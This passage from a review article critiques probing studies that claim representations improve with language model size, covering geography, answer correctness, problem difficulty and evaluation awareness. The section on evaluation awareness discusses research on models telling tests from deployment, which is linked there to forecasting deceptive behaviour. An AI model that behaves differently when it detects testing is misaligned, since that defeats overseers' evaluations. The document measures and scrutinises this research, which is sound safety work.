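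Another result in the paper is better evidence against width as the explanation. Probes on BERT-Large predicted coordinates as accurately as probes on Pythia-1B, which has three times as many parameters and twice the width. Because the two model families differ in design and training, this shows only that width alone does not determine the score. The multilingual model XLM-R did worse than other models of its size, which also suggests that training matters.

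Godey and colleagues chose their test places at random, so almost every test city shared a country with cities in the training set. This makes the test easier: in Gurnee and Tegmark's results, the 70B model's error on places in the world more than doubled when the training set had no places from the same country. Part of the rise in accuracy with model size could therefore come from larger models identifying a place's country more reliably.

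Their error analysis also fits an explanation based on stored facts. Accuracy improved on every continent as models grew, but so did the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality. The coefficient would have stayed the same if errors had fallen by the same proportion in every country, so larger models improved proportionally more where their errors were already low. Errors also tended to be lower for places in countries that the training text mentions often, although this correlation was mild.

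Neither paper on places compares its models with fixed word vectors of the same width. This baseline would help, since Liétard and colleagues found that the language models of 2021 encoded little more geographic information than Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

### Correct answers in eleven models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer to a question is correct. The main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. They report that AUROC rises with size within a family, from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.84 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.94 in Qwen2-7B to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B.

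The full results are less regular. GPT-2 Medium already scored 0.84, and the Llama models scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Qwen gain of 0.01 is half the standard deviation between test folds. The two Qwen models also come from different generations and were trained differently.

The equal-dimension results support the claim better than the headline scores do. Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS) to find the directions in the hidden states that covary most with the labels, then gave a probe the first $k$ of them. The table compares those scores with the score of the probe that reads every dimension.

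| Model | Width | All dimensions | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=8$ | $k=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.763 | 0.676 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 0.84 | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.881 |
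| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.92 | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.94 | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

With one or three PLS directions, AUROC rises with size in all three groups, and the drop from Llama 3B to 8B disappears. Qwen2.5-14B leads Qwen2-7B by 0.10 at $k=1$, ten times its lead at full width. This is good evidence that empty dimensions don't explain the larger models' lead, because the first PLS direction for two classes of equal size is the difference between the class averages, and a difference-of-means probe becomes less accurate as empty dimensions are added. But PLS uses the labels to choose its directions from the model's full width, so it still has more to choose from in a wider model, including any nonlinear functions of the text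 that the architecture supplies without learning.

Cho and colleagues conclude from the peaks in this table that correctness occupies 2 to 8 dimensions. This is separate from the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which they estimate at 8 to 12 at the best layer. They argue that if the information were spread over many directions, adding more could not hurt the probe. But adding directions can hurt even then, because each one has to be estimated from about a thousand examples and adds its own error. The full-width probe also beat the best small subspace in nine of the 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.07, so the small subspace misses some of the information.

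The paper's most interesting evidence on abstraction is how well probes transfer to other datasets, although Cho and colleagues do not use it to compare model sizes within families. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets covering school science, common sense and fact checking. Probes trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one did better. The table gives the share of above-chance AUROC that these probes retained, relative to probes trained on the target dataset itself.

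| Model | Trained on other datasets | Trained on the target dataset | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.503 | 0.677 | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.561 | 0.728 | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.729 | 0.870 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.799 | 0.901 | 75% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.848 | 0.898 | 87% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.934 | 93% |

The larger model retained more in each family, as expected if its representation of correctness is more abstract. Cho and colleagues warn that size and instruction tuning are confounded in their set of models, because every model under 1 billion parameters is a base model and every larger one is instruction-tuned. This affects the comparison between GPT-2 and Llama but not the comparisons within each family. Three pairs of models is a small sample, and the probes in the two columns used slightly different numbers of directions (5 and 8).

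Extra dimensions seem to have hurt transfer. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all 3,584 dimensions had an AUROC of 0.50 on science questions and 0.47 on common sense, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for a probe on five PLS directions. Width alone is therefore unlikely to explain why probes transfer better in larger models, although only an untrained baseline could rule it out.

### Problem difficulty and small training sets

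Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for the difficulty of competition mathematics (AMC), programming problems (Codeforces) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The difficulty ratings come from human results for the first two sets and from language models' results for the third. The score is Spearman's $\rho$, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the problems. For each dataset, they fitted a power law to the gap between each model's best score and a perfect one:

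$$1 - \rho = C\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. Doubling the size of a model therefore shrinks the gap by about 3%, 4.5% and 1.4%, compared with the 14% that Wu and Wei measured for true and false statements. Size accounted for 40% of the variation between models on AMC and 12% on GSM8K, on the logarithmic scale of the fit.

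Lugoloobi and Russell report that AMC scores improve from 0.82 to 0.89 with model size. Their scaling law explains less than half of that improvement, so most of the spread between models must have other causes. Starting at 0.82, a fiftyfold increase in parameters multiplies the gap to a perfect score, 0.18, by $50^{-0.045} = 0.84$, which gives a score of 0.85.

Width could matter more here than in the other studies because the probes had few training examples. Each dataset has 500 problems, and five-fold cross-validation leaves 400 for training. That is fewer than the width of even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so any of these probes could fit its training ratings exactly. By the formula of Njaradi and colleagues for least-squares probes without a penalty, the error from noisy ratings would shrink about sevenfold between widths of 1,536 and 8,192. The score could therefore improve with size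 even if the larger model represented difficulty no better. A well-tuned penalty would weaken this effect, and reducing every model's representations to the same number of dimensions would test whether width explains the improvement.

Choosing each model's best layer and token position on the same folds used for its final score also favors deeper models. This advantage is probably small, at most about 0.005 if errors were independent across layers and positions, but the score rises by only 0.03 over a fiftyfold range of model sizes.

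The 60 models also include many fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. On Codeforces, specialized training raised the scores of 7B Qwen models by 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered those of 32B models by 0.05 to 0.06. These changes, at a fixed width, are larger than the difference of about 0.02 that the fitted law predicts between the two sizes.

Pooling model families can hide a size effect or create a false one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.757 on Codeforces and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.812, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.12, almost twice the pooled value. The best evidence that learning affects this representation comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the probe for human-rated difficulty improved along with the model's accuracy, although the model's width stayed the same.

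### Evaluation awareness and a failed replication

The boldest of the five claims concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that probe-measured awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They say this law can be used to forecast deceptive behavior in future models.

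Their probe is a difference of means computed from 203 pairs of prompts. They applied it to 400 prompts from another dataset, half from evaluations and half from deployment, averaged the score over each prompt's tokens, and kept each model's best layer. They plot the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranks nearly every evaluation prompt below the deployment prompts scores as well as one that ranks them correctly, and a direction that reverses on new data counts as awareness. Choosing the best layer on the same 400 prompts also raises the score expected by chance. With 200 prompts per class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of 0.029, and the best of 18 independent layers would typically lie 0.06 from 0.5.

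The evidence for a law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues give no exponent, and Gemma-3, with five sizes, is the only family with more than two among the models behind the main result. The largest Gemma-3 model did not follow its family's pattern. GPT-OSS-20B's score depended heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen2.5 family out of the main analysis, citing reports that Qwen models were trained on benchmark data. Their appendix shows that awareness did not increase with size in Qwen.

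Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Family | Peak AUROC, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
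| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | 0.873, 0.694 |

Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so some of the movement within Qwen2.5 is noise, but the fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise. Manek also tested whether the models had memorized the prompts, by asking them to complete truncated questions and by measuring how predictable the text was to them. Neither test found any sign of memorization, which removes the stated reason for leaving Qwen out, although the models may still have had broader exposure to discussions of AI evaluation. The study shows that the law is not general, but it did not include Gemma-3 and so does not overturn the result for those models. Where probe accuracy does not rise with size, there is no increase to attribute to either abstraction or width.

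Manek found that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones, and cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are evidence against this. Its best layer is the first of 48 (relative depth 0.021). Manek reads each hidden state just before the layer's attention step, so at the first layer it is only the token's own word vector. The probe's direction comes from the token that answers each training prompt, such as A or B, so at this layer it can only be a multiple of the difference between those two letters' vectors. That direction has no connection to testing, yet it separated the prompts with an AUROC of 0.754, so the words of the prompts reveal the label.

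*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with a different dataset. Its deployment prompts come from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and its evaluation prompts come from three benchmarks, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the source. The probes separated the two sets in all six models tested, with peak AUROCs above 0.7, and could already do so in a base model before assistant training. The models hardly ever mentioned being tested, and probe scores barely correlated with whether they did. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states made the models mention being tested more often. This shows that the direction affects behavior, but not that it represents evaluation rather than benchmark style.

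### Few sizes, different training data and mixed families

Most of these papers have two or three sizes in each family, which is too few to establish a trend. If size had no effect and scores differed only by chance, the larger of two models would score higher half the time, and scores for three models would rise with size one time in six. In Manek's scores for six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger model is ahead in seven of the 15 possible pairs and behind in eight, so a paper with only one of those pairs could report either result.

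Training data also tends to change with model size. Developers often train all the models in a family on the same text, as they did for Pythia, but comparing models across generations, such as Qwen2-7B with Qwen2.5-14B, changes both size and data. Pooling families makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy depends only on the amount of training text. One family, with models from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, scores 70% at every size. Another, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, scores 85% at every size. A single curve fitted to all the points rises with size, although size has no effect in either family.

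Giving each model family its own intercept in the regression removes this error, because only differences within families then affect the slope. Separating model size from width still requires a comparison at equal dimension.

A larger model learns more from the same training text, so a rise in probe accuracy within a model family may reflect more stored facts. None of the five papers controls for this by comparing models only on places or questions that all the models get right.

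The table compares the checks in the five papers. "None reported" means the paper describes no such check, and "none in the main analysis" means the main size comparison omits the check.

| Paper | Held-out units | Control task | Untrained baseline | Equal-dimension test | Transfer test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Countries, states, decades and other blocks | None reported | None reported | Yes, with leading principal components, but no discussion of model size | Yes, to new blocks and new types of item | Accuracy rises within Llama-2; mostly consistent with more stored facts |
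| Godey and colleagues | Random 20% of places | None reported | None reported | Copied dimensions only, which cannot test width | None reported | Accuracy rises in many families; effect of width unknown |
| Cho and colleagues | Whole questions | None in the main analysis | None in the main analysis | Yes, with 1 to 32 PLS directions | Yes, to other question sets | Larger models lead at equal dimension and transfer better, but on few sizes |
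| Lugoloobi and Russell | Random fifths of 500 problems | None in the main analysis | None in the main analysis | None in the main analysis | None in the main analysis | Weak trend that width or training differences could produce |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | A separate set of 400 prompts, also used to pick the layer | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes, to the separate set, but reversed rankings count as success | No general law; Manek found no consistent rise in three families |
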